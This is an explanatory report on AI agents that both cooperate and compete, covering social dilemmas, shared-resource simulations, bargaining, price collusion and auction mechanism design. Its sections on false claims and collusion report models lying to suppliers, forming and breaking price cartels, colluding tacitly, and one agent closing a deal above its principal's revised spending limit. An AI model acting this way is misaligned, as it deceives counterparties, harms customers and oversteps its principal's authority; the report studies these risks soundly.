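# Rules, Shared Protocols and Ethical Monitoring for AI Agents That Both Cooperate and Compete

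## What is a mixed-goal system of AI agents, and why does it need rules?

A mixed-goal system, which researchers also call mixed-motive, is a group of AI agents whose interests partly coincide and partly conflict. For example, a company might use a software agent to buy servers from a supplier that sells through its own agent. Both companies gain if the sale goes through, but every dollar added to the price goes from the buyer to the supplier. Firms have always dealt with each other on such terms, and contracts, trade customs and courts govern those dealings. When language models do the bargaining, part of that work moves into software design. Someone has to decide what conduct the marketplace rewards, how agents exchange offers, and who checks afterwards what they did.

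A large language model (LLM) by itself only turns text into text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, defines an LLM agent as a model inside a software loop that lets it plan a step, act through tools such as code or web access, observe the outcome, and plan again. The agent acts on the authority of its principal, the person or organisation that answers for its actions. Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when they are linked in a way that lets one agent's behaviour depend on another's. The link can be a message, or just a file that both agents read and write.

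Having several principals matters more here than having several agents. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) distinguish "vertical" coordination, getting a machine to do what its principal intends, from "horizontal" coordination among parties whose preferences all count. Solving the vertical problem does not solve the horizontal one, since an agent that serves a buyer perfectly will press the supplier as hard as the buyer would like.

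### Shared, opposed and mixed goals

Mixed-goal systems cover everything between fully shared and fully opposed goals. When agents share a goal, whatever raises one agent's payoff raises the others' too. A typical case is a team of agents that one firm sets to write and test the same program. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes such a team's task as maximising a single welfare function, for instance a weighted sum of everyone's payoffs. When goals are opposed, as in chess, one side's gain is always the other's loss.

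Pure conflict is unusual among possible games. Dafoe and colleagues note that two players with two choices each, who rank the four possible outcomes from best to worst, can face 144 distinct games, and in the overwhelming majority of these the players have some interest in common. Adding a third player nearly always gives some pair a reason to work together, even if only against the remaining player. The count does not measure how often each game occurs in practice, but Dafoe and colleagues judge that pure conflict is also rare in the real world, and Hao and colleagues similarly call most realistic settings mixed.

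Researchers have nevertheless mostly built systems whose agents share goals. *Beyond Self-Talk* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how LLM agents communicate, sorts 68 studies by goal. The agents cooperate in 49, compete in 4, and do both in 15. Yan, Zhou and colleagues write that mixed goals create difficulties in mechanism design (the incentives in the rules), protocol standardisation (common formats for messages) and ethics, and that these systems need coordination and monitoring to stay stable and ethical. They cover this in two sentences and report no experiment on it, so it is best read as a statement of the problem.

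### One deal in numbers

Reid and colleagues describe a company whose procurement agent may spend up to $20,000 on server hardware and negotiates with suppliers' agents in an online marketplace. Suppose the servers are worth $20,000 to the buyer and cost the supplier $16,000 to provide. A sale then creates a gain of $4,000, and a price of $18,000 gives each side $2,000.

Price is not the only term. The agents must also settle the delivery date and the configuration, and each can either disclose what its principal really needs or misstate it to gain leverage over the price. If both are candid, they find the version of the order that is worth most and share the $4,000. If only one misstates, the order fits less well and the total gain shrinks to $3,000, but the misstating side has bargained from the better position and takes all of it. If both misstate, they end up with a poor order worth $2,000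 and split that. In thousands of dollars, with the buyer's gain first:

| | Supplier's agent is candid | Supplier's agent misstates |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer's agent is candid** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Buyer's agent misstates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this pattern the prisoner's dilemma. If the supplier is candid, the buyer's agent gets 3 by misstating and 2 by being candid. If the supplier misstates, the buyer's agent gets 1 by misstating and 0 by being candid. Misstating is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it does better whatever the other side does. The same is true for the supplier, so both misstate and each gets 1. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing only its own. If the buyer's agent alone became candid, it would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual candour is not an equilibrium, because either side could go from 2 to 3 by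 misstating.

But total welfare, here the sum of the two gains, falls as more agents misstate. It is 4 with two candid agents, 3 with one and 2 with none, because each agent that misstates raises its own gain by 1 and lowers the other's by 2. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, though all would be better off if all cooperated.

One way out is to give each agent a stake in the total. Hao and colleagues write the payoff of a mixed-motive agent as

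α × (own payoff) + (1 − α) × (shared payoff),

where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures self-interest. If the shared payoff is the sum of both gains, the table above yields a sharp threshold. With α above one half, misstating still dominates; with α below one half, candour does. The buyer would thus have to configure its agent to weigh the joint total more heavily than the buyer's own gain, and if the supplier did not do the same, the supplier would take 3 and leave the buyer with nothing. In a single deal neither company has a reason to go first.

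The incentive to lie is strongest in a single deal between strangers, since companies that expect to trade again have more to lose from a lie. In a larger market, agents can also collude against a third party or use up a resource they all need, dangers that a two-by-two table leaves out.

The table also doesn't show how the agents' interests shift during a purchase. Reid and colleagues define mixed motives as a shared interest in the task succeeding combined with differing interests in how to distribute the value. While the agents look for a delivery date that suits both the supplier's warehouse and the buyer's technicians, a better date raises the total and both companies can gain. Once they have settled the date and configuration, only the price is left, and raising it from $18,000 to $19,000 changes the buyer's and supplier's gains from 2 and 2 to 1 and 3. After signature their interests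 converge again, because both companies need the delivery to arrive. The stages also affect each other, since a deadline that the buyer's agent discloses while arranging delivery weakens its position when the two bargain over price ten minutes later.

Some designers build this sequence into the marketplace. On NegotiateAI, a platform where agents trade fresh produce, a matching algorithm first looks for a common interest. It compares what a seller offers and a buyer wants on price, quantity, timing, location and quality, according to MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *How MIT Students Taught AI Agents to Trade* (2026). It opens a negotiation only if it finds a zone of possible agreement, a range of terms that both sides could accept. The agents then bargain over the terms within that range.

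### What a mechanism, a protocol and monitoring each contribute

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns agents' reports or actions into outcomes and payments. For example, the marketplace could fine a company $1,500 whenever its agent misstates its needs. Misstating to a candid partner then earns 1.5, while candour earns 2. Against a partner that misstates, candour earns 0 and misstating earns −0.5. Telling the truth is then each agent's best strategy, a property economists call incentive compatibility. But the marketplace can fine only the misstatements that are caught. If it catches half of them, the expected fine is $750, less than the $1,000 gained by misstating, and the old equilibrium returns. The marketplace must also be able to compare what an agent stated with what its company later did, which is hard if every company keeps its records in a different form.

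A protocol is a shared specification of how agents find each other, format messages and track tasks. The Agent-to-Agent Protocol (A2A) is a current example. A protocol like this lets the buyer's agent find suppliers and read their offers. The related Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data instead of to other agents. Agents that share a format can still interpret the same message differently. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer and a supplier share a record that lists the item as coffee, the delivery date as 03-07-2026 and the quantity as 18. The buyer's agent reads 18 bags on 7 March, and the supplier's agent reads 18 crates on 3 July. Even a message that both sides understand may not be credible. Dafoe and colleagues discuss the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together. A hunter's announcement of "stag" is credible in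 this game because, if the partner believes it, the hunter does best by keeping to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent whose partner believes its promise of candour does best by breaking it, so a better channel for promises does not change the outcome.

Monitoring means watching conduct, judging it and sanctioning it. For the two companies, it might consist of logs of every offer, a reviewer who compares them with what each side knew and delivered, and a power to fine or suspend. But monitoring may catch a breach too late to prevent the loss. In Reid and colleagues' server purchase example, the buyer realises partway through the negotiation that it meant to authorise $10,000, not $20,000, and lowers the limit. Its agent checked the limit only once, at the start, and closes the deal above the new one. A monitor would spot the breach, but the supplier may already be shipping, and the buyer's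 practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process. A protocol requiring the agents to exchange confirmations before committing, or a rule imposing a cooling-off period, could have stopped the loss. A reviewer also needs a standard to judge by, because companies may disagree about whether an exaggerated deadline is deceit or ordinary haggling.

### Who is in a position to set the rules

That depends on what already binds the companies. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three governance tiers, according to the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

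Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent. It writes all their objectives, so it can in effect choose each agent's α, and it can read every log. Conflict is still possible, since two divisions of one firm can have divergent interests, but someone has the authority to resolve it.

Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment under an agreement or a platform's terms. Each organisation controls its own agent, and the shared framework governs how the agents interact. The buyer and the supplier are in this tier if they trade under a standing contract or in a marketplace with terms of participation. Neither can inspect the other's agent or unilaterally undo a commitment.

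In open environments, no central authority governs the agents, and they may meet counterparties that nobody has vouched for. Reid and colleagues advise companies in these environments to assume that any counterparty may be adversarial, however cooperative it appears at first. Voluntary standards, such as shared identity registries, can provide a minimum of trust, but Reid and colleagues consider this infrastructure still largely immature.

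A company can misjudge its own tier. A customer-service system designed for human customers looks like singular governance, but once a customer uses an agent to contact it, the system includes an agent that the company does not control.

### How common such systems are

Mixed-goal systems of LLM agents were scarce in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, and found that organisations had many agents but rarely connected them by design. Coding tools were an exception, since one agent hands sub-tasks to others, but those agents share a goal. In negotiations between companies, the other side was usually a person. Pactum's agents bargain with human suppliers on behalf of Walmart, and HappyRobot's agents negotiate freight rates with carriers that are largely human. The firms consulted may not be representative, but these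 named cases are consistent with the finding. Narrower software is further along. Automated bidders already compete in electricity and advertising markets, and retailers' pricing systems respond to competitors many times a day.

AI agents already make deals with each other, but mostly in trials. In *Project Deal*, the AI developer Anthropic ran a one-week classified-ads marketplace for employees of its San Francisco office, with agents based on its Claude models representing both buyers and sellers. The NegotiateAI team ran 182,812 simulated negotiations, and more than 90% ended in agreement. As of August 2026, the team had not yet begun its pilot with live suppliers and buyers, and its design leaves final approval of each deal to a human supervisor, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy.

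The most advanced case is GigaNetwork, a platform that the Russian bank Sber presented in June 2026, on which companies' agents find counterparties, hold tenders and agree terms. Псковская Лента Новостей's *Сбер представил платформу для автономных сделок между ИИ-агентами компаний GigaNetwork* (2026), drawing on the bank's press service, lists the first pilots, including a purchase of electrical parts by the fertiliser maker PhosAgro. People still set the goals and the limits of authority, and check the result. Chugueva's *Experts unlock next AI frontiers, from agentic trade to robot ballet* (2026) reports that in November PhosAgro's agent bought 100 tons of reagent from the agent of an Indian company, Pharcos, for over 30 million rupees (about $322,600).

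A sum of that size is too large for a laboratory exercise, but Sber presented the deal as a demonstration at its own conference. In the Ведомости interview *Александр Ведяхин* (2026), the bank's first deputy chairman said only that agents may soon become usual parties to deals. On 4 December 2026, Venkit, Wu and colleagues at the software company Salesforce still placed the consumer version in "the near future" in *When Agents Meet* (2026). Their example is a personal assistant that talks to the sales agents of three car dealerships.

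Many companies may enter a mixed-goal system without planning to, because consumers can use agents without approval from a risk department. Reid and colleagues report that these agents are starting to appear as users of customer-facing services. Payment systems already support them. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which lets cardholders authorise an agent to complete purchases, launched in Australia in January 2026.

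## What goes wrong when agents both cooperate and compete?

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides the failures of multi-agent systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together. In conflict, agents with partly different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for at least one of them without making the others worse off. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as when rival sellers keep their prices high.

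The server purchase can fail in each of these ways. The two agents may agree on a delivery date but interpret it as different days. They may both misstate their principals' needs and end with $1,000 each when they could have had $2,000 each. Or the supplier's agent may keep its prices in line with those of rival suppliers, so the buyer pays more wherever it goes. Hammond and colleagues expect better models to miscoordinate less because they will be better at communicating and at predicting each other. But conflict and collusion come from the agents' incentives, and more capable agents could make both worse.

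### Incompatible conventions

Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination with two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. They trained one copy further on US driving rules, which require cars to pull right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, which require them to pull left. Another model described a road scene to both copies, and each chose what to do. The copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 without the extra training.

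Each trained copy did what its own rules required, so a test of either one alone would have found nothing wrong. A newer model, however well it drove, would still need to know which rules the other car follows or have time to communicate with it. Communication would be enough here because both cars share the goal of a clear road and, as in the stag hunt, each can rely on the plan the other announces.

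### Overusing a shared resource

Agents that share a resource face a social dilemma each time they decide how much to take. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) simulates this problem in GovSim. In its fishery, five agents share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Every month each agent privately chooses its catch, then sees what the others caught and discusses it with them. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, but if fewer than 5 tons remain, the stock never recovers. The agents can therefore take 50 tons a month from a full lake, or 10 each, and it will be full again the next month.

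Suppose one agent takes 20 tons while the others take 10. That leaves 40 tons, which double to 80. To refill the lake, the five must cut the next month's catch to 30 tons, or 6 each. Over the two months, the greedy agent catches 26 tons, 6 more than if all five had taken 10 each month. Each of the others catches 16 tons, 4 less, and the group as a whole catches 10 less. If all five take 20 tons in the first month, they empty the lake. Each then ends with 20 tons instead of the 120 it could have caught in a year.

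Many of the models that Piatti and colleagues tested did that. The researchers ran each model five times in the fishery and five times in each of two other scenarios with the same arithmetic. In the pasture, each sheep eats one of 100 hectares of grass a month. In the pollution scenario, each pallet of goods a factory makes pollutes 1% of a river. Most models never kept a resource alive for the full 12 months, and Llama-3-70B exhausted it in the first month every time. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource alive all year in 53.3% of runs, and its agents gained an average of 66 units each out of a possible 120.

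Piatti and colleagues attribute the failures to poor foresight. When a model had to choose a harvest alone, it picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. When the researchers reminded agents what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount, the resource lasted four months longer on average. The reminder also stated the sustainable amount, so it may have helped agents do the arithmetic as much as it helped them reason ethically. Conversation also helped, since agents that could not talk overused the resource by 22%.

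Even a group that had found a sustainable level was easy to disrupt. Piatti and colleagues had a newcomer that sought only its own profit join groups of four GPT-4o agents. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the average gain fell from 66 to 34.8. In some runs, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

Those models are several generations old, and later tests suggest that foresight was only part of the problem. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), a study of agents that share an energy supply, cites experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation. It adds that capable models can fail even when they lose nothing by coordinating. In the CoopEval benchmark, models likewise defected when no mechanism supported cooperation.

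*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse* (2026) lets the agents in a GovSim fishery make their own rules. After each harvest, they discuss rules, write them as short computer programs and vote. A rule can fine an agent for an excessive catch, move fish from one agent to another, or expel a member. In the harshest version, the lake cannot feed all five agents. They drafted laws that would have saved the group, including some that expelled members, and then voted them down, though they evidently foresaw the collapse. The agents voiced ethical concern about expulsion throughout, and whether the vote was a failure depends on whether four agents ought to expel a fifth to survive.

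*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that GovSim also gives every agent the same rights to the resource. Companies that share a warehouse or a data network seldom have equal power over it, so a group of agents that manages the GovSim lake well might still fail to manage a resource that one member controls.

### False claims and betrayed trust

Each side in a bargain knows something the other would like to know, such as the worst price it would accept. Suppose the supplier's agent asks $18,000 for the servers, and the buyer's agent falsely replies that a competitor has quoted $16,500. The servers cost the supplier $16,000, so it matches the price to gain $500 rather than nothing. The lie raises the buyer's gain from $2,000 to $3,500, and the extra $1,500 comes entirely from the supplier.

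So far the lie has only moved money between the two companies. But if the buyer's agent invents a quote of $15,500, the supplier will withdraw and the companies will lose the $4,000 that a sale would have created. Suppliers that see many invented quotes will also stop believing genuine ones.

Some recent models make false claims when they bargain. The testing company Andon Labs has models run simulated vending-machine businesses, in which they buy stock from suppliers and set prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that another distributor was quoting less. Andon Labs had seen very similar behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but it had largely disappeared in Opus 4.8. Deceptive bargaining therefore does not rise or fall steadily with each new model, and a company that upgrades its agent cannot assume that the new one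 will bargain as the old one did.

An agent can also deal honestly for months and then cheat once. Suppose the supplier expects ten more orders like the first, each worth $2,000 to it, and will lose them all if the buyer discovers a lie. Cheating on an ordinary order brings an extra $1,000 but risks $20,000 of future trade, so the supplier's agent is honest. Then the buyer places an order 25 times the usual size. Cheating now brings an extra $25,000, more than the future trade is worth, so the agent cheats, though its goal hasn't changed. The buyer is poorly protected because the agent's honest record persuaded it to place a large order and stop checking the details, even though that record only shows how the agent behaves at the stakes it has already faced.

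The best evidence from a market with real goods comes from Project Deal, an office marketplace in which Claude agents traded on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees, each with a budget of $100. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without going back to the employees for approval. One agent excused a slow reply by falsely claiming it had been busy moving house, which served no evident bargaining purpose.

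Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. Employees carried out the deals from only one run, in which every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In two of the other runs, each agent had a 50% chance of using the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. With the same buyer and seller, a broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

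The employees hardly noticed the difference. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Hammond and colleagues would not class a low price as conflict, since the buyer gains what the seller loses. The problem is fairness, and a principal who cannot see the loss will not complain about it. However, the employees were volunteers trading with colleagues, and Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive.

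### Collusion by agreement

Agents that deplete a shared resource, such as a lake, hurt the companies they work for, so those companies will eventually want to correct them. Collusion between agents, however, usually enriches the companies at their customers' expense, and a company whose agent has settled on high prices may notice only the higher profits.

Collusion is explicit when the parties communicate about it, and tacit when they only observe and respond to each other's actions. Neither term implies a motive. Reid and colleagues use "colluding" to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without attributing intent to the software.

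Agents that can write to each other do collude explicitly. In one version of Andon Labs' test, several models run competing machines at the same location. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price cartel in this test. When Fable 5 later competed with Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. A forum post, *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, reports that in eight-round auctions, all the models tested used a message channel to agree on price floors and enforce them, though nothing in their instructions suggested it.

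Such agreements do not always hold. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a round between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The three coordinated their prices by email, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon sold below the minimum price it had suggested. It finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. One round is not enough to establish that breaking its promise earned Sol the lead. But the temptation is the same as in the server purchase, because a seller does best when only its rivals keep to the agreement.

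### Collusion without messages

Tacit collusion works through the expectation of retaliation. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, simulate a market in which two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to supply. Customers favour the cheaper product, but not all of them switch to it. The demand formula implies these profits for a single round:

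| Prices | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price, 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge the monopoly price, 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| The first undercuts to 1.66, the second stays at 1.92 | 41.2 | 20 |

The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, and the monopoly price is what one owner of both firms would charge. Starting from 1.92, a seller that undercuts gains 7.5 in that round. If its rival responds with the competitive price, both earn 22.3 in the next round, and the undercutter loses 11.4. A single round of retaliation therefore makes undercutting unprofitable for a seller that values the next round about as much as this one. Neither seller has to send a message or make a promise, and customers pay about 31% more.

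German petrol stations offer a test outside the laboratory. Self-learning pricing software became widely available to them in 2017, and they must by law report every price change in real time, so each station's software can track rivals' prices closely. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examined what happened to margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices. Stations do not disclose whether they use the software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as how often a station changed its price and how fast it reacted to competitors. Because stations that choose the software may also differ from the rest in other ways, the researchers relied on how widely each station's brand had adopted it, which should not depend on conditions at a single station.

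Margins rose at stations that adopted algorithmic pricing if they had local competitors, but not if they had none. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only where every station had adopted it. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, put the average increase at roughly 15%, and at almost 40% where all stations adopted. The estimates changed between versions of the study. Assad's first working paper gave 28% for two-station markets, a figure Hammond and colleagues still quote, and the January 2021 working paper gave about 38%, or 3.2 cents a litre.

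If the software had simply predicted demand better, stations without competitors should also have gained. The timing also points to tacit collusion. In the 2021 version of their paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues found that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted the software. By then, a station was more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, while its response to price increases had not changed. One would expect this pattern if the software had learned that undercutting is unprofitable. The evidence is indirect because the researchers worked from prices and never saw the code. They also state that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the firms.

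### Language models as price setters

A language model can set prices without the long and costly training in its market that software learning by trial and error needs. Fish and colleagues had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds, in 21 runs with each of two instructions. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profit, and kept notes for itself. The agents could not communicate, and neither instruction mentioned collusion. Prices rose above the competitive level under both instructions. When the agents were told, with repeated emphasis, to put long-run profit first, they earned close to what a monopolist would. Prices were lower when the agents were told that a lower price usually sells more.

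To find out why, Fish and colleagues searched the agents' notes. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The researchers then rewound the runs, replaced an agent's plans with one of these sentences, and let the agent choose again, and it set substantially higher prices. Written plans to avoid a price war therefore raise prices, but they appear so rarely in the notes that they are probably not the whole explanation.

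Later experiments show that collusion depends heavily on which sellers are in the market. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, and varied the sellers. In their experiment, a patient agent is told to maximise profit over a long period, and a short-sighted agent over a short one.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
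|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

A short-sighted seller gives too little weight to a future price war to be deterred from cutting prices, and a seller that cannot see its rival's prices cannot reliably punish a cut. Pairing models of different sizes does not help customers, because the larger model sets a high price and the smaller one follows. Keppo and colleagues also paired an LLM agent with an older kind of learning program, and prices stayed within 8% of the competitive level.

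Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, reproduced high prices in one set-up but not in another. In their main market, the products are identical and the cheaper seller takes every customer, which normally drives prices down to cost. Agents that saw a full record of both sellers' prices and set one price each round kept prices high when they competed with each other. Other agents saw only a summary of past results every 25 or 50 rounds and replied with a range of prices and a probability for each. Their prices moved towards the competitive level because every failed attempt at a high price led them to try lower ones.

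When Bichler and colleagues mixed agents with different set-ups, one agent sometimes kept its price high while the other regularly sold just below it. Prices then kept moving, and this instability is a further problem, but both sellers could still charge more than cost. An auditor who checks only an agent's instructions and model could therefore miss what determines the price. Bichler and colleagues avoid calling these results "collusion" because the word has a legal meaning.

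Sellers can also collude tacitly by dividing up markets, not just by coordinating prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which firms run by language models with lasting memory divided several product markets among themselves without exchanging messages.

### Are laboratory markets too simple?

Most of these experiments have two sellers, often running the same model, with unchanging demand and no new competitors. Real markets are more complicated, and Keppo and colleagues' results suggest that this matters, since the price increase almost disappeared with five sellers.

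Fish and colleagues have tested part of the objection. In the August 2026 version of their paper, prices stay high when they add random noise to demand, make the products unequal, or give the firms different pricing algorithms. The result also holds with GPT-5.2, a far more capable model than GPT-4. Their finding on mixed algorithms is in tension with Keppo and colleagues', so the outcome probably depends on which algorithms compete. Mixing algorithms usually shrinks the price increase without removing it, and a rise of 7% or 10% is still expensive for customers.

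The petrol stations provide evidence from a real market, where margins rose despite competition, but their software did not use language models. Fish and colleagues note that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools, as has Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. Keppo and colleagues consider such deployments too recent to have produced public data at scale. The laboratory results therefore show that language models can keep prices high without instructions to do so, but nobody yet knows how often they do it in real markets.

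If pricing agents collude, customers may have little recourse. Clark and Ershov explain that competition authorities have focused on explicit communication between firms, and that a firm that adopts pricing software on its own would not break the law in most jurisdictions. Investigators could use emails like those between the vending agents as evidence, but two agents that only watch each other's prices leave no evidence except the prices themselves. This makes tacit collusion hard to detect as well as to punish.

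## What can mechanism design guarantee, and what is impossible?

Sellers that keep their prices high are responding to the rules of their market, so one remedy is to change the rules. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to do this. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, describes it as game theory in reverse. Game theory predicts what self-interested players will do in a given game, while mechanism design starts with a desired outcome and looks for a game that leads self-interested players to it.

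The main obstacle is private information, which only one side holds. A designer who knew the servers' value to the buyer and their cost to the supplier could order a sale whenever the value exceeded the cost. But the designer has to get these numbers from the two agents, and either may gain by misstating its own.

### What designers want from a mechanism

An efficient mechanism gives each item to whoever values it most, so a sale takes place exactly when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost. Individual rationality means no agent expects to lose by taking part, which matters whenever agents are free to walk away. Budget balance means the mechanism needs no outside money. The strong form requires the seller to receive exactly what the buyer pays, while the weak form also lets the operator keep a surplus.

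Incentive compatibility also has a stronger and a weaker version. Under the stronger, dominant-strategy version, honesty is an agent's best choice whatever the others report. Under the weaker, Bayesian version, honesty is best on average, given the agent's beliefs about the others' private information and provided that they are honest too. Hao and colleagues, in their model of mixed-motive agents, require any rewards or penalties that a designer adds to the agents' payoffs to satisfy incentive compatibility and budget balance.

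A designer could choose among countless formats, from sealed bids to weeks of haggling. The revelation principle narrows the search, because any outcome agents reach in an equilibrium of some game can also be reached by a mechanism in which they report their private information directly and honesty is an equilibrium. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) gives the argument. For any bargaining game, a designer can build a coordinator that asks each side confidentially for its value, works out how a trader with that value would have played, and carries out the result. Lying to the coordinator is then equivalent to playing the original game as if one had a different value. Nobody gains from doing that in equilibrium, so nobody gains from lying.

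The principle also broadens impossibility results, because if no honest mechanism can produce an outcome, no equilibrium of any form of bargaining can produce it either.

### Selling one computing slot

Suppose a cloud provider auctions one slot of computing time to three agents, whose principals value it at 10, 7 and 4. If the winner pays its own bid, the first agent gains nothing by bidding 10. It has to guess what the others will bid and bid slightly more, and if it guesses too low, the slot goes to the agent whose principal values it at 7.

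In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid honestly, the first agent wins, pays 7 and gains 3. Its bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays. The table gives its gain from an honest bid, a low bid and a high bid:

| Highest rival bid | Agent bids 10 | Agent bids 6 | Agent bids 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
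| 12 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The low bid loses a slot worth having when the best rival bids 7, and the high bid wins at a loss when the best rival bids 12. Honest bidding does at least as well in every row, so it is a dominant strategy and the agent doesn't need to guess what its rivals will bid.

### The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism extends this idea to any number of items. Each agent reports its value for every possible outcome, and the auctioneer chooses the outcome with the highest total. Each agent then pays

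(the best total the others could reach without it) − (the total the others get in the chosen outcome).

An agent pays for the harm its presence does to the others. In the auction above, the other two agents would get a total value of 7 without the winner and 0 with it, so the winner pays 7. If the provider had two identical slots and each agent wanted one, the agents with values of 10 and 7 would win. The others would get 7 + 4 = 11 without the first winner and 7 with it, so it pays 4. The second winner also pays 4.

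Honesty is optimal because the payment makes each agent's gain equal to total welfare (its own value plus the others' total) minus a number the agent cannot influence. The auctioneer is already trying to maximise total welfare, so a false report cannot lead the auctioneer to a better choice. VCG thus aligns the agents with the group without any company having to lower its agent's α, the weight on self-interest.

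*Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* (Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan, 2002) states that VCG payments are the only payments that give both incentive compatibility and efficiency. A designer who wants to avoid VCG's weaknesses therefore has to give up one of the two.

### Bidding rings

VCG protects against an agent that lies alone, but not against agents that lie together. Suppose the agents with values of 10 and 7 agree that the second will not bid. The price of the single slot falls from 7 to 4, so the provider loses 3 and the winner's gain rises from 3 to 6. The winner can pass some of the extra 3 to its partner. The slot still goes to the agent that values it most, so a check on efficiency would not detect the collusion.

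The second-price rule removes the reason to lie to the auctioneer, but it also helps keep the ring together by removing the reason to cheat on it. To take the slot, the partner would have to outbid an agent that is willing to bid 10, and it would then pay 10 for a slot worth 7 to it. If winners paid their own bids, the ring's winner would bid just above 4, and the partner could take the slot for 5 and gain 2.

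Oversight can weaken such agreements. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), LLM agents acted as buyers and sellers in a continuous market, and the sellers colluded less under regulatory oversight. Pressure to earn more profit made them collude sooner and more strongly. A provider can also limit its losses by setting a reserve price, below which it will not sell. With a reserve of 6, the ring pays 6 instead of 4, but the provider sells nothing on days when every value is below 6.

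### False names

A single agent can also manipulate VCG by pretending to be several. Lehmann and colleagues give an example with two items, which could be a processor and its storage. One agent values the pair at 6. A rival needs both items and values the pair at 5. If the first agent bids honestly under one name, it wins and pays 5.

Now suppose the agent enters under two names, one bidding 4 for the processor and the other 4 for the storage. Together they beat the rival's bid of 5 for the pair. Each name pays only for the loss it causes the other bidders, and those bidders include the agent's other name. Without the first name, the rival would win both items, and the other bidders would get a total value of 5. With it, they get only the 4 that the second name bid for the storage, so the first name pays 1. The second name pays 1 by the same calculation, and the agent gets both items for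 2 instead of 5.

The trick can also send the items to the wrong agent. If the pair were worth only 3 to the agent, it would still win with the same two bids and pay 2. The agent would gain 1, but the group would lose 2, because the rival values the pair at 5.

Bidding under false names is useless in the auction for a single slot, because an extra bid can only raise the price. Lehmann and colleagues prove more generally that false names are never profitable when the other bidders' combined valuation has decreasing marginal value, meaning that an item adds no more value to a large bundle than to a small one. The rival in the example violates this condition because storage is worth nothing to it without the processor. Many computing jobs need several resources at once, so computing markets are vulnerable to false-name bidding.

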